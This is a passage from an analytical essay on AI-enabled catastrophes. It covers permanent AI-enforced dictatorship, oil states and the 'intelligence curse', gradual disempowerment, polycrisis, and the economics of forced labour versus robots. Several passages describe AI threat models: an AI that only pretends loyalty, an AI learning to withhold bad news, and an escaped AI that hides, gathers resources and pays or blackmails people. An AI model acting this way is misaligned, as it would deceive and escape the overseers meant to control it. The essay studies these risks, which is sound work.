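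More capable AI could remove the threat from insiders by doing their jobs. Loyal AI soldiers and officials would make a coup easier to stage, but they would also protect a ruler who already had them. To get to that point, he would have to replace the army and the security service while the people in them could still resist, and they would have good reason to act before he finished.

Surveillance works better against revolts. Few people want to be among the first to protest if the police can identify them the same day, so a protest may never grow large enough to be safe to join. This part of the argument has the best evidence, although that evidence covers only small protests. Identifying everyone in a crowd of a million doesn't help much if the police refuse to arrest them, and a ruler who still depends on people's work and taxes can't imprison them all.

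Advanced AI would have its largest effect on succession. A party can use today's surveillance to identify young officials who sound disloyal, and perhaps to keep them from promotion. But surveillance can't make the others believe in the party's ideology, and ambitious officials would soon learn what to say. If an AGI enforced the founder's constitution, his successors' beliefs would matter much less.

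However, a constitution that nobody can change also binds the dictator who wrote it. Many rulers would probably rather keep an override so that they can change their minds, but they would have to leave it to someone when they die, and the succession problem would return. So a ruler has a strong motive for this kind of lock-in only if he cares more about his ideology than about his own freedom of action and does not expect to live forever.

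### Bad information and dependence on the AI

Dictators often make mistakes because nobody dares to tell them the truth. Better surveillance might help, since a ruler who can read private messages doesn't need to ask frightened officials what people think. But people who know their messages are being read will censor what they write, and local officials can still enter false data.

Preventing protests could even leave the ruler worse informed. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that news of local unrest is useful to China's central government because it reveals problems that local officials would prefer to hide. If facial recognition keeps protesters at home, those problems remain but go unreported. Forethought's essay predicts that advanced AI will forecast events so well that rulers will seldom lose power by mistake. That may be true if the AI has accurate data and the ruler listens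 to it. But if a ruler punishes bad news, his AI might learn to withhold it, as his officials did.

The regime would also depend more on its AI over time. Earlier sections described the danger of an AI that only pretends to be loyal, but a perfectly loyal one could fail too. The original AGI would have to apply its constitution to inventions, ideas and perhaps kinds of minds that its designers never imagined. If it interpreted a phrase in an unexpected way, there might be no human left with the authority to correct it. The regime might then last for a very long time without preserving what its founders wanted. This could be better or worse than the original plan for the people living under it, but they would be just as unable to change it.

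### From one country to the whole world

Even a regime that had solved all its internal problems could still lose a war or fall behind its rivals. Caplan's dilemma implies that repression makes this more likely, but *AI-tocracy* gives some evidence against that. Companies that won their first police contract after local unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years than otherwise expected, an increase of about 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Other AI companies didn't seem to suffer.

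So at least in facial recognition, repression helped innovation instead of stifling it. This may be an unusually favourable case, because the police have exactly the data that the developers need. It doesn't follow that a closed society would keep up in medicine or physics, or that its future leaders would stay loyal after spending time abroad.

Foreign states also matter because even a permanent dictatorship in one country leaves the rest of humanity free to do something better. Dictatorship could become an existential catastrophe in a few ways. One state might gain so large a lead in AI that it could conquer or dominate all the others. Surveillance technology might spread until every country had a stable dictatorship, although those dictatorships could go to war with each other. Or the world might create a single government for good reasons and then lose control of it.

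Caplan worries most about world government, and warns that people who turn to it for protection against global catastrophes may bring about a worse one. His warning applies to the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom considered, since a single authority running it would have no outside rivals like those that have helped end past tyrannies. A world government's mistakes would also threaten it less, because nobody outside could exploit them.

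Forethought's essay suggests that settling space might make a permanent regime more secure, if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. But easy defence would also protect free societies. It would preserve whatever distribution of power existed when settlement began, so a tyranny would benefit only if it had already taken over the world.

### The six questions

The surveillance that exists and the dictatorship that people fear get very different answers.

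| Question | Surveillance in China | A permanent world dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Party leaders, local officials and the police | The rulers of a dominant state, or whoever captures a world government |
| Why would they do it? | To prevent unrest and keep the party in power | To keep power indefinitely, or to impose an ideology on everyone who comes after them |
| What does AI add? | It identifies people and tells officials whom to investigate | It replaces insiders who might rebel, and keeps the regime's goals the same after its founders die |
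| Which obstacles must fail? | Anonymity and the cost of watching so many people | Coups, revolts, succession, serious mistakes, failures of the AI and foreign rivals, all at once |
| What makes the result worldwide and permanent? | Nothing so far | The absence of any outside rival, and an AI that enforces the founders' goals |
| How capable must the AI be? | Systems from the 2010s were enough | Probably AGI at least, and it would have to stay reliable for far longer than any institution has lasted |

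## Oil states and rulers who do not need their people's work

Even a dictator whose cameras can identify every protester needs most people to keep working and paying taxes, and so do democratic governments. Some writers think this need is a large part of why ordinary people have rights and decent incomes. If AI did the work, governments and companies could lose that reason to treat people well. No state has ever been able to do without its people's labour, but some have needed it less because they could live off oil.

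### What people gain from being needed

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten whoever is in charge, by voting or by rebelling. A government that relies on taxes collects more when its citizens earn more, so it has a reason to build schools, roads and honest courts. Similarly, Silicon Valley firms gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because good programmers were scarce and could leave.

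The intelligence curse is the loss of the state's incentive to invest in its people once AI can do nearly all paid work better and more cheaply than they can. Drago and Laine expect large firms to stop hiring juniors, then replace their existing staff level by level, because a firm that refused would lose to its competitors. Income would go to the owners of the AI, data centres, land and energy. The state would tax those owners and would no longer gain financially from educating everyone else.

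Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, joined OpenAI in 2026 to lead a team on such questions (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), an essay that launched the team's blog in August, Ball applies the same argument to force as well as money. He argues that autonomous machines could replace soldiers, police and officials, and revenue from data centres could replace taxes. Ball warns that people can lose power while they still vote.

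Ball wants an arrangement in which no small group can dominate the rest, but he doesn't yet say how to get it. He doesn't want to spread AI as widely as possible, since a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions would also be badly balanced. He writes in a personal capacity, not for OpenAI, one of the companies that Drago and Laine expect to collect the profits.

Some historical evidence suggests that people have more power when their rulers need them. Drago and Laine cite research on ancient warfare, which found that power and wealth became less concentrated once armies consisted of massed infantry. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, but iron could arm a large part of the population. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that autocrats in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education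 and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies about two generations later. But it is easy to pick examples that fit a theory, so it helps to compare many countries.

### How oil money frees a ruler

A rentier state is one that gets much of its revenue from outside payments, usually for oil, instead of from taxes on what its people produce. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes several ways in which this could keep a dictator in power:

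- The ruler can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how he spends the money.
- He can buy support with jobs, subsidies and favours.
- He can pay for a larger security force.
- The country can get rich without the social and cultural changes that usually accompany growth and tend to produce democracy.

The idea about taxes comes from early modern England and France, where many historians think demands for representation began in response to monarchs who wanted more revenue. It may not apply everywhere. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led to demands for accountability. Heavy taxes there had led to revolts, but not to pressure for democracy.

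The first three mechanisms could work with AI profits as well as with oil. The last one is less relevant, because the countries likely to get rich from AI have mostly been through those social changes already.

### Whether oil really hinders democracy

Ross tested the claim using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He found that oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule, even after he accounted for other influences such as Islam, and that this held outside the Middle East too.

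The causation could run the other way, since a badly governed country may depend on oil because no other industry can survive there. In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to address this by comparing each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no systematic evidence of a resource curse. They also tracked 53 states that relied on oil or minerals and concluded that resources had helped or made no difference in 45 of them and might have harmed the other eight.

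Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that each side was right about a different period. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments there nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, and rulers had the money for the first time. Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least $100 worth of oil per person became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often, or five times as often if the threshold is raised to $500.

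Andersen and Ross also found a mistake in Haber and Menaldo's study of the 53 states, which had no control group of countries without oil. Most of the 53 states did become more democratic, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy over the same period.

This reply is convincing about the missing control group, but the change around 1980 is less certain. One of the two researchers was defending his own earlier finding, and communism collapsed in eastern Europe after 1980, where many countries with little oil became democratic for reasons that had little to do with taxes. The result did hold when the researchers moved the break to any year from 1982 to 1990. There are also regional exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning, who found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without. Ross's later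 review of the whole literature, summarised in Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, still concludes that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

There is fairly good evidence that oil money has helped existing dictators since the 1970s. That doesn't show that oil money turns democracies into dictatorships, which is the change people in democracies would have to fear from AI.

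### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Even among dictatorships, oil has led to very different results. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. The same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which leads rulers to spend more on welfare. This spending greatly benefited Omanis but gave them no power to remove their sultan.

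Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth. By Ross's measure, fuel exports as a share of the economy, it was the 16th most oil-reliant country, one place above Iran. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for every Norwegian. The usual explanation is that Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. It had been one since 1905, and it had capable officials, little corruption and a critical press. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study of other countries by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

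This is encouraging for democracies that might soon get rich from AI, but Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil. Most of the rest depends on people who work, so its government has never been in the position Drago and Laine describe. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, and most of its people live in extreme poverty. Since the shares are so similar, the difference between the two countries must come mainly from their institutions and history.

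### A state budget before and after

An invented economy shows how the incentives would change. Before AI, wages come to 600 and profits to 400. The state takes 40% of wages, including taxes on what workers buy, and 10% of profits. The tax on profits supplies 14% of its revenue, slightly more than the 11.5% that corporate taxes contributed in the average OECD country in 2022. AI then doubles the economy, but nearly all the income becomes profit. At the old rates, revenue would fall from 280 to 230, so the government doubles the tax rate on profits.

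| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 100 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,900 |
| Tax on wages | 240 | 40 |
| Tax on profits | 40 | 380 |
| Total revenue | 280 | 420 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 86% | 10% |

The state is now richer, and it depends on its workers even less than Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. A training programme that costs 10 and raises wages by 5% would once have added 30 to wages and 12 to tax revenue, so it would have paid for itself. Now it would add 5 to wages and 2 to tax revenue, and the state would lose 8. A tax strike by half the workers would now cost the government less than 5% of its revenue, down from 43%.

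By the same figures, the state could afford to be generous. Workers used to keep 360 after tax and now keep 60. To replace the lost 300 and keep funding the same public services, the government would have to raise the tax on profits to about 28%. Owners would still keep more than three times the old economy's total pre-tax profits. Poverty in such a country would therefore be a political failure, since there would be plenty of money to prevent it.

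### Where the comparison with oil fails

The intelligence curse could be worse than the resource curse. Oil revenue lets rulers do without taxpayers, but they still need soldiers and officials, who can desert, take bribes or mount a coup, and their people might still revolt. This is probably why Oman's rulers shared the oil money. If AI could also do the work of soldiers and officials, as in the coup scenarios described earlier, a ruler would have less to fear from everyone else. AI also doesn't run out as oil does, so its owners would have one less reason to develop other industries.

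In other ways the comparison overstates the danger of AI. Oil made governments rich in places where many people had never had much power. The countries that lead in AI include old democracies, where courts, parties and a press would already be in place when the money arrived.

AI also differs from oil in who would get the profits. Andersen and Ross found that oil had little effect on democracy when foreign companies kept most of the money. A country that hosts no major AI company might lose its wage taxes to automation and have few AI profits to tax instead. Its government would be both poor and independent of its workers, a combination no oil state has faced. If a country does host such companies, they might be able to move their data centres abroad, which is impossible with an oil field.

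### How people could lose influence without a plot

In the intelligence curse, powerful people stay in control but have less reason to care about everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the powerful might eventually lose control. They call this gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the economy. In the United States, consumers do about 70% of the spending, and workers have received about 60% of income for over a century. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money and customers have earned some to spend. If AI takes over the work, people lose the income that lets them influence what the economy produces. Managers who insist on checking every decision will be slower than rivals who let AI decide. Kulveit and colleagues think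 more and more activity could then serve other AI-run businesses, even while growth figures look excellent.

Wages could be misleading for a while. In simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has automated every task.

Culture has also depended on people, because ideas needed human minds to spread. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI could keep such an ideology in circulation without any followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small, mostly harmless example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. People shared its conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the stories became training data for later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, would imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

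Ministers might ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them, until the laws became too complicated for anyone to follow without AI. Elections could continue but no longer determine most real decisions.

Each of these losses could speed up the others. Companies can use lobbying and advertising to protect their interests, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A company that replaces its workers has more money for both, and can use them to make further automation easier. People with less income have less to spend on campaigns, unions or newspapers that might oppose it. Remedies could also give the state more power over people. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, they rely entirely on the state instead of on employers, at a time when the state no longer depends on them. If the state protects people from AI propaganda, it gains more control over what they hear.

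All of this could happen without malicious people or an AI that seeks power. A manager might adopt AI to keep up with a competitor, a minister to shorten queues at the tax office, and a lonely person to have some company. Every AI involved might do exactly what its user asked, so aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

If people permanently lost the ability to decide their own future, that would be an existential catastrophe even if they lived comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues think it could also end in extinction, if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy or let the supply chains for food decay. They cite the researcher Andrew Critch, who puts the chance of extinction through such a gradual handover at about 50%. The step from losing control to extinction seems the weakest part of the argument. In a vastly richer economy, keeping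 everyone alive would cost a tiny share of output, so people would die out only if everything with any influence were unwilling to spend even that. But people today could easily afford to leave far more land to wild animals, and they don't.

### Objections, and whether voters could act in time

Some jobs may survive because people want a human to do them, as most parents would with teaching. Drago and Laine reply that a government that gains nothing from educated workers may not fund schools. But a government that can lose an election still has to please parents, so their reply holds only if voters have already lost their influence.

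*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) fairly criticizes gradual scenarios in general for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. AI development needs investors, customers and reliable electricity, and a country where most people had lost their incomes might have riots, bank failures and a government desperate to stop the process. Drago and Laine partly answer this by arguing that the economy could do without ordinary customers, because states and rich owners would still want things such as weapons or a colony on Mars. Their argument works better for a late stage than for the years when most companies still sell to the public.

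The most hopeful objection is that voters could secure their share in advance, while they still have jobs and can strike. Norway did something like this, since it was already a democracy when it found oil. Voters could demand a public fund that owns part of the AI companies, or a guaranteed income written into the constitution.

There are several replies. Ball borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written guarantees that nobody has the power to enforce. Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, a history which concludes that large reductions in inequality have come from mass war, revolution, state collapse or plague, and hardly ever from deliberate political choice. They add that a country that taxes AI heavily to support its people may fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's argument that owning property isn't enough either, since the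 English landed aristocracy started out strong but lost its power to industrialists.

These replies make a stronger case that citizens could lose their share than that they would. The aristocrats lost their political dominance, but most people would gladly accept what they had left. Shares that citizens own would also be harder to take away than a monthly payment, because the government would have to confiscate them openly. The worst problem may be that, if wages rise before they collapse, voters will feel the least need for protection in the years when they could most easily get it.

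Kulveit and colleagues recommend first measuring things such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. They also suggest taxes on AI revenue, human oversight of important decisions, and AI representatives that argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more the limits cost, the more companies and countries will try to avoid them. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

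### Several lesser harms at once

A catastrophe could also come from several problems that humanity could survive one at a time. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides this argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will make one another much worse, and together they will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has an insatiable goal. The harms include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents and unemployment.

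The second claim is that if two harms would do damage *a* and *b* separately, together they do *a* + *b* + *i*, where *i* is large. For instance, a cyberattack that closes hospitals might kill 1,000 people, and a disease outbreak might kill 20,000 if the hospitals are open but 35,000 if they are closed. The two together would then kill 36,000 people instead of 21,000, so *i* is 15,000. Disinformation about a vaccine would add more deaths.

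But *i* can also be negative. For example, an early accident might frighten governments into adopting rules that prevent a larger one later, and people who distrust everything they read online may be harder to recruit for a violent cause. Bales leaves out ways AI could help, such as better defences against cyberattacks, because the aim is to show that the danger is plausible enough to study. The argument therefore doesn't show how likely such a catastrophe is.

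Even a very large *i* doesn't make the damage permanent, since societies have recovered from war, plague and famine at the same time. Permanent damage also requires something that prevents recovery. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) suggests one way this could happen, in which small disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a single event triggers a collapse. Gradual disempowerment would make this more likely, because people who had handed farming, medicine and government over to AI might no longer know how to run them when the AI failed.

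### The six questions

Accounts differ on who acts and why. In the intelligence curse, governments and owners of AI neglect people who no longer benefit them. This neglect requires no hatred or plan, but a ruler who wants to abolish elections would find it easier. In gradual disempowerment, almost everybody acts, for ordinary reasons. In Bales's version, the actors range from terrorists to hospitals that buy unreliable software.

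AI gives rulers and employers a substitute for the people they have always needed. This could end in catastrophe only if elections, unions, courts and public ownership all failed to protect people while their work still gave them some leverage. The threat of revolt would also have to be too weak to protect them, as it seems to have been in Equatorial Guinea but not in Oman.

Competition between countries could spread this loss of influence worldwide, since a country that kept its people in charge might fall behind those that didn't. But countries that shared the wealth would probably be more stable, and it isn't obvious that they would fall behind. The loss would be permanent only if AI-run security forces could put down any revolt, or if no one understood the AI systems well enough to take back control of them.

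The AI would have to be cheaper and better than people at nearly all work, including most physical work, so it would need capable robots. It would not have to be superintelligent or have goals of its own. Much weaker AI might be enough to cause each of the harms in Bales's version, but it probably could not make the damage permanent.

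## Serfdom, slavery and what enslavement would require

A ruler who doesn't need people's work may neglect them rather than enslave them, since enslaving people means catching, guarding and feeding them. For most of history, masters did this to get labour, which AI might eventually provide more cheaply.

Enslavement can mean three things here. People might have to work for human masters who use AI to control them, or for AI systems themselves. Or they might live under total control even though nobody wants their work.

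Most work used to involve force or the threat of it, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) point out in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*. They also cite an International Labour Organization estimate, published in 2009, of more than 12.3 million forced labourers worldwide, a fifth of them coerced by states.

### Why landowners wanted serfs

In *The Causes of Slavery*, Domar (1969) argued that masters have most to gain from forced labour when workers are scarce. His main example was Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 but had become serfs, unable to leave their landlords, a century later. Moscow was fighting long wars and couldn't pay its soldiers out of taxes, so it gave them land to live off. But land was plentiful, and conquests along the Volga added more. Many peasants moved to the new land, and landowners competed for the ones who stayed.

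Suppose a peasant can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on his own farm. A landowner with similar soil has to offer him about 100 sacks to work on the estate, which leaves the landowner nothing. If the law forbids the peasant to leave, the landowner can let him keep 50 sacks and take the rest. Domar notes that Russian serfs survived, and even multiplied, while working for themselves half the time or less.

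Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, though any two can. The northern United States had free land and free farmers, but no large class of landowners who didn't work. Russia had free land and such a class, so its peasants lost their freedom. The outcome depends on what the government does, which Domar admitted he couldn't explain.

If the population grows until land is scarce, an extra worker produces little more than he eats. Wages fall to subsistence, so a free worker costs hardly more than a slave, and landowners can live on rent. Domar thought owning people would then become pointless, and the slaves would go free "provided they stay poor". AI that did most of the work would also make labour abundant, so by the same argument it should remove the economic reason for slavery.

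### Why the Black Death had opposite effects

The plague of the mid-fourteenth century made workers scarce across Europe. Serfdom later grew stronger in much of eastern Europe, consistent with Domar's hypothesis, but declined in the west. Domar conceded that his hypothesis did little to explain the decline in England. He guessed that landowners there were divided, because those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates.

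The historian Michael Postan thought that the scarcity of labor had helped the serfs, since they could leave for empty farms or workshops in the towns. Another historian, Robert Brenner, replied that population couldn't explain the outcome when the same fall in population had opposite results, and he attributed the difference to class struggle.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model shows how scarcity could push either way. An employer first decides how much to spend on "guns", which here include guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts. A worker who refuses the job gets *ū* − *g*, where *ū* is what he can expect elsewhere and *g* is the harm the employer can do him before he gets away. The threat lets the employer pay him less. The employer pays wages only when the work succeeds, which happens with probability *a*, and *a* rises with the worker's effort. One more unit of guns therefore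 saves *a* units of wages on average, and the employer keeps buying guns until

*ηχ*′(*g*) = *a*,

where the left side is the cost of the next unit. Coercion and effort go up together, and anything that makes guns cheaper (a lower *η*) increases both.

Scarce labour makes goods more expensive, so employers use more force to get more effort from workers. But it also raises what workers can earn elsewhere, which reduces coercion. The result depends on which effect is larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the plague a worker's output is worth 10 and he could earn 6 elsewhere, a gap of 4. In the west the figures rise to 12 and 10, so the gap shrinks to 2 and coercion falls. In the east they rise to 13 and 7, so the gap widens to 6 and coercion increases. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give plausible reasons for such a difference. Eastern Europe had few towns where a serf could find work,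 and it was selling crops to western Europe.

Countries differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to test Domar's theory well. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) instead compared villages within Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, using data from 1757. An earlier version by Klein and Ogilvie covered 11,349 villages. The villages all had the same political institutions, and serfs needed their landlord's permission to leave. Landlords extracted more forced labour in villages with more land per worker, although the effect was not very large. Domar therefore seems to have been right about places where serfs could not easily leave.

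AI could both weaken and strengthen the incentive to use forced labour. Cheap machine-made goods would reduce the value of human work, leaving less reason to force people to do it. But people who had lost their jobs to AI would have fewer alternatives to coercive work, and automated surveillance would lower the cost of coercing them. If AI replaced office workers long before robots could pick fruit or lay pipes, forced labour might become more profitable for a while.

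### What a forced worker and a robot cost

Domar showed that a slave owner may keep his slaves even if free workers would produce more, as long as slaves are cheap enough to make up for it. Once robots can do manual work, employers can compare the cost and output of robots with those of slaves or free workers in the same way.

Suppose food and guarding cost $10 a day for a person who works ten hours. The forced worker then costs $1 an hour. The figures that Forethought quotes for a humanoid robot, $18 an hour and perhaps less than $1 later, come from Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, who assumes that a robot works day and night for three years. His inputs give roughly these costs per hour:

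| | $100,000 robot | $10,000 robot | $2,000 robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $3.80 | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Maintenance | $3.80 | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Running the AI | $10.00 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Total | about $18 | about $0.80 | about $0.20 |

The $100,000 robot is the kind available when Todd was writing. He expects the price to fall to $10,000 if production grows a thousandfold, assuming robots follow the pattern of solar power, which became about 20% cheaper with each doubling of production. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would cut the price to about a tenth (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The $2,000 robot is more speculative and depends on humanoid robots needing far less material than cars. For the AI, Todd uses the price of OpenAI's most expensive model in January 2025 and assumes that efficiency will triple every year, which makes the cost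 negligible after six years.

Forced labour saves a master money only while a machine that does the same work costs more. If forced labour costs him $1 an hour and a robot costs $18, he saves $17 an hour by using the person. If the robot costs 80 cents, he loses 20 cents an hour.

The point at which robots become cheaper than forced workers depends on the assumptions. A $10,000 robot that had work for only ten hours a day and still wore out in three years would cost almost $1.90 an hour, so the forced worker would be cheaper. If AI guards cut the cost of keeping a person to $5 a day, he would cost 50 cents an hour, less than the 80-cent robot. But people have to eat, so their cost can't fall indefinitely, and the 20-cent robot would still be cheaper. If the forced worker did only half as much per hour as the robot, using him for the same work would cost twice as much.

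The example leaves out illness, children, escapes, sabotage, guards who change sides and the cost of capturing people, most of which make forced labour more expensive. It also treats all work as alike, but according to Klein and colleagues, Bohemian landlords used serfs mainly for unskilled, easily checked tasks and paid people for work that needed care.

The robot estimates may be too optimistic. Todd says robots barely have a toddler's dexterity, so the $18 machine can't yet do most of the work in question. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that many industrial customers want robots to work 99.99% of the time, which the manufacturer Agility has achieved only in some applications. Cost forecasts also differ a lot. *The Sub-10 Dollar Hourly Wage*, from the investment bank William Blair, suggests that operating costs could fall below $10 an hour by the early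 2030s. At $9 an hour, a robot would still cost nine times as much as the forced worker. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future* predicts less than $1 an hour before 2035.

Cheap robots also help only if there are enough of them. Todd thinks converted car factories might make a billion robots a year in less than five years. Without those factories, output would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion, even if it doubled every year. A master who couldn't get enough robots might use people as well.

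Most employers use free workers today largely because laws forbid slavery and people can resist it. The price of robots doesn't explain this, since robots at $1 an hour would undercut most wages too. Until robots become cheap, the danger would come mainly from a regime that still wanted people's labour and used AI to remove their legal protection and their ability to resist.

### Whether an AI would need servants

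An AI that had escaped from its developers might have no robots. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, call an AI "young" if it is somewhat more capable than people but not yet superintelligent. They expect an escaped young AI to hide, improve itself and acquire robots and other resources, while its owners and perhaps rival AIs try to stop it. Until it had enough robots, it would presumably need people to build and repair its machines.

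That gives it a reason to want human labour, but not necessarily to use force. An AI in hiding has nobody to guard its workers, and open threats would give it away. It could pay or blackmail people instead. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine ransomware (a program that locks computers until the owners pay) that uses its earnings to pay people to spread and improve it. They also argue that an AI that cooperates with its owners has an advantage over one that has to hide and fight, and could turn against its owners later.

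In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), the biophysicist Gregory Stock claims that AI would not need to enslave people because they already serve it willingly. He says they build its data centres and power stations, mine its metals and make its chips, all quite cheaply, and that many neglect their families to do so.

This is a good argument against the idea that AI would need physical force, but calling such people servants stretches the word. Engineers at a chip factory work for wages, and their employers build data centres because customers want to use AI. The engineers can quit, and governments can still stop the construction. People would be servants in a stronger sense only if they couldn't stop even when they wanted to.

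An AI might still use force if weapons improved faster than robots' manual skills. A drone that can find and kill a runaway doesn't need to be able to repair a turbine. An AI that had taken power, or a human dictator, might therefore be able to guard people for some years while still needing their work.

Such a period might not end in freedom. In a scenario that Stock describes but doesn't believe in, AI waits a century while people build robots to run its factories and come to depend on it for everything. It then switches itself off, lets nearly everyone die, and restarts with the robots. No one in that story is forced to work, but the AI lets people live only as long as it has a use for them.

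### Subjection when work is worthless

A ruler with cheap robots would gain nothing from other people's work, and neglecting those people would probably cost less than controlling them. He would need some other motive to keep them in total subjection.

Domar mentions that masters may keep slaves for prestige even when slavery is no longer profitable, as a relic of the time when it was. In Russian novels of the early nineteenth century, a landowner's status depended more on how many "souls" he owned than on how much land. Robots might be a poor substitute for slaves kept for status, because the master wants other human beings to obey him. Some sexual exploitation might continue for a similar reason. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite an estimate in which 14% of forced labourers were forced sex workers.

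But the desire for status seems unlikely to lead rulers to enslave everyone. If 25 rulers each kept 100,000 servants, they would hold 2.5 million people, about one in 3,000 of those now alive. That would be a terrible crime, but the rulers would need another reason to enslave the rest.

Fear of revolt applies to far more people, and could give a ruler reason to use cameras, curfews and camps. But it is strongest while people can still do harm. If robots could easily defeat any revolt, the ruler would have less to fear. If they couldn't, he might decide to kill people instead of guarding them. Slaves have had a little protection because their labour was valuable, but people whose work is worthless wouldn't have even that. Forethought warns that such concentrated power could lead to atrocities.

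Ideology seems the most likely motive for controlling everyone indefinitely. A ruler who wants all people to worship him, or to live by his doctrine, can't get that from robots or from people he ignores. The political education camps in Xinjiang suggest that a state will spend money to control people for reasons other than their labour.

A cruel ruler also needs living victims, and obedient AI would let him act on cruelty that hardly anyone else shared.

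### What would make enslavement last

Forced labour for profit would probably be temporary. It might begin when AI made people cheap to guard and end when robots became cheaper than people. But institutions can outlast the reasons for them. Emperor Joseph II formally abolished serfdom in Bohemia in 1781, but peasants there still owed forced labour until 1848. New technology can also strengthen slavery. Domar points out that Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which separated cotton fibre from the seeds, made American slavery much more profitable.

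Slavery is also harder to end if nobody can escape. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a runaway has a probability *γ* of ending up with another employer who uses force. What he can expect from leaving is

*ū* = *ũ* − *γG*/(1 − *γ*),

where *ũ* is what he would earn in free work and *G* is the average level of coercion. If *γ* is 0.5, the runaway subtracts *G* once. If it is 0.9 he subtracts it nine times, and if it is 0.99 he subtracts it 99 times. Free towns kept *γ* low for many serfs in western Europe. Under a world government that enslaved people, or if every country did so, *γ* would be close to 1, and running away would be nearly hopeless.

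The rulers would also have to keep wanting slaves. A regime that wanted labour would lose its reason to keep slaves once robots were cheap enough, and one built on a ruler's vanity or cruelty might change when he died. An ideological regime could last much longer if it had AI that enforced its founders' goals, as in the permanent dictatorship discussed earlier. Enslavement is therefore most likely to become an existential catastrophe when the rulers want slaves for reasons other than labour.

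### The six questions

| Question | Forced labour for people | Forced labour for AI | Subjection without labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Rulers or owners with weapons and surveillance | AI systems that have escaped control or taken power | The rulers of a dominant state or a world government |
| Why would they do it? | Forced workers cost less than robots or free workers | They need people to build and repair machines | Ideology above all, but also status, cruelty or fear of revolt |
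| What does AI add? | Cheaper guarding, and fewer other jobs for people to go to | A master that can direct and watch many people at once | Guards who never refuse an order |
| Which obstacles must fail? | Laws against slavery, resistance and places to escape to | The same, and the option of simply paying people | Resistance, places to escape to and the cheaper option of neglect |
| What makes the result worldwide and permanent? | Probably nothing, if robots become cheap | Probably nothing, if the AI can build robots | The lack of any refuge, and AI that keeps the founders' ideology in force |
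| How capable must the AI be? | Good enough to guard people reliably | More capable than most people, but short of robots | Able to replace soldiers and nearly all workers, and reliable for a very long time |

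## Simulated nuclear crises with AI in command

Rulers who want servants or worshippers need people alive, but a nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity without either side wanting that. It could start because each leader feared defeat or expected the other to strike first. AI could make such a war more likely if governments let it control their weapons, or even if they only relied on it for information and advice.

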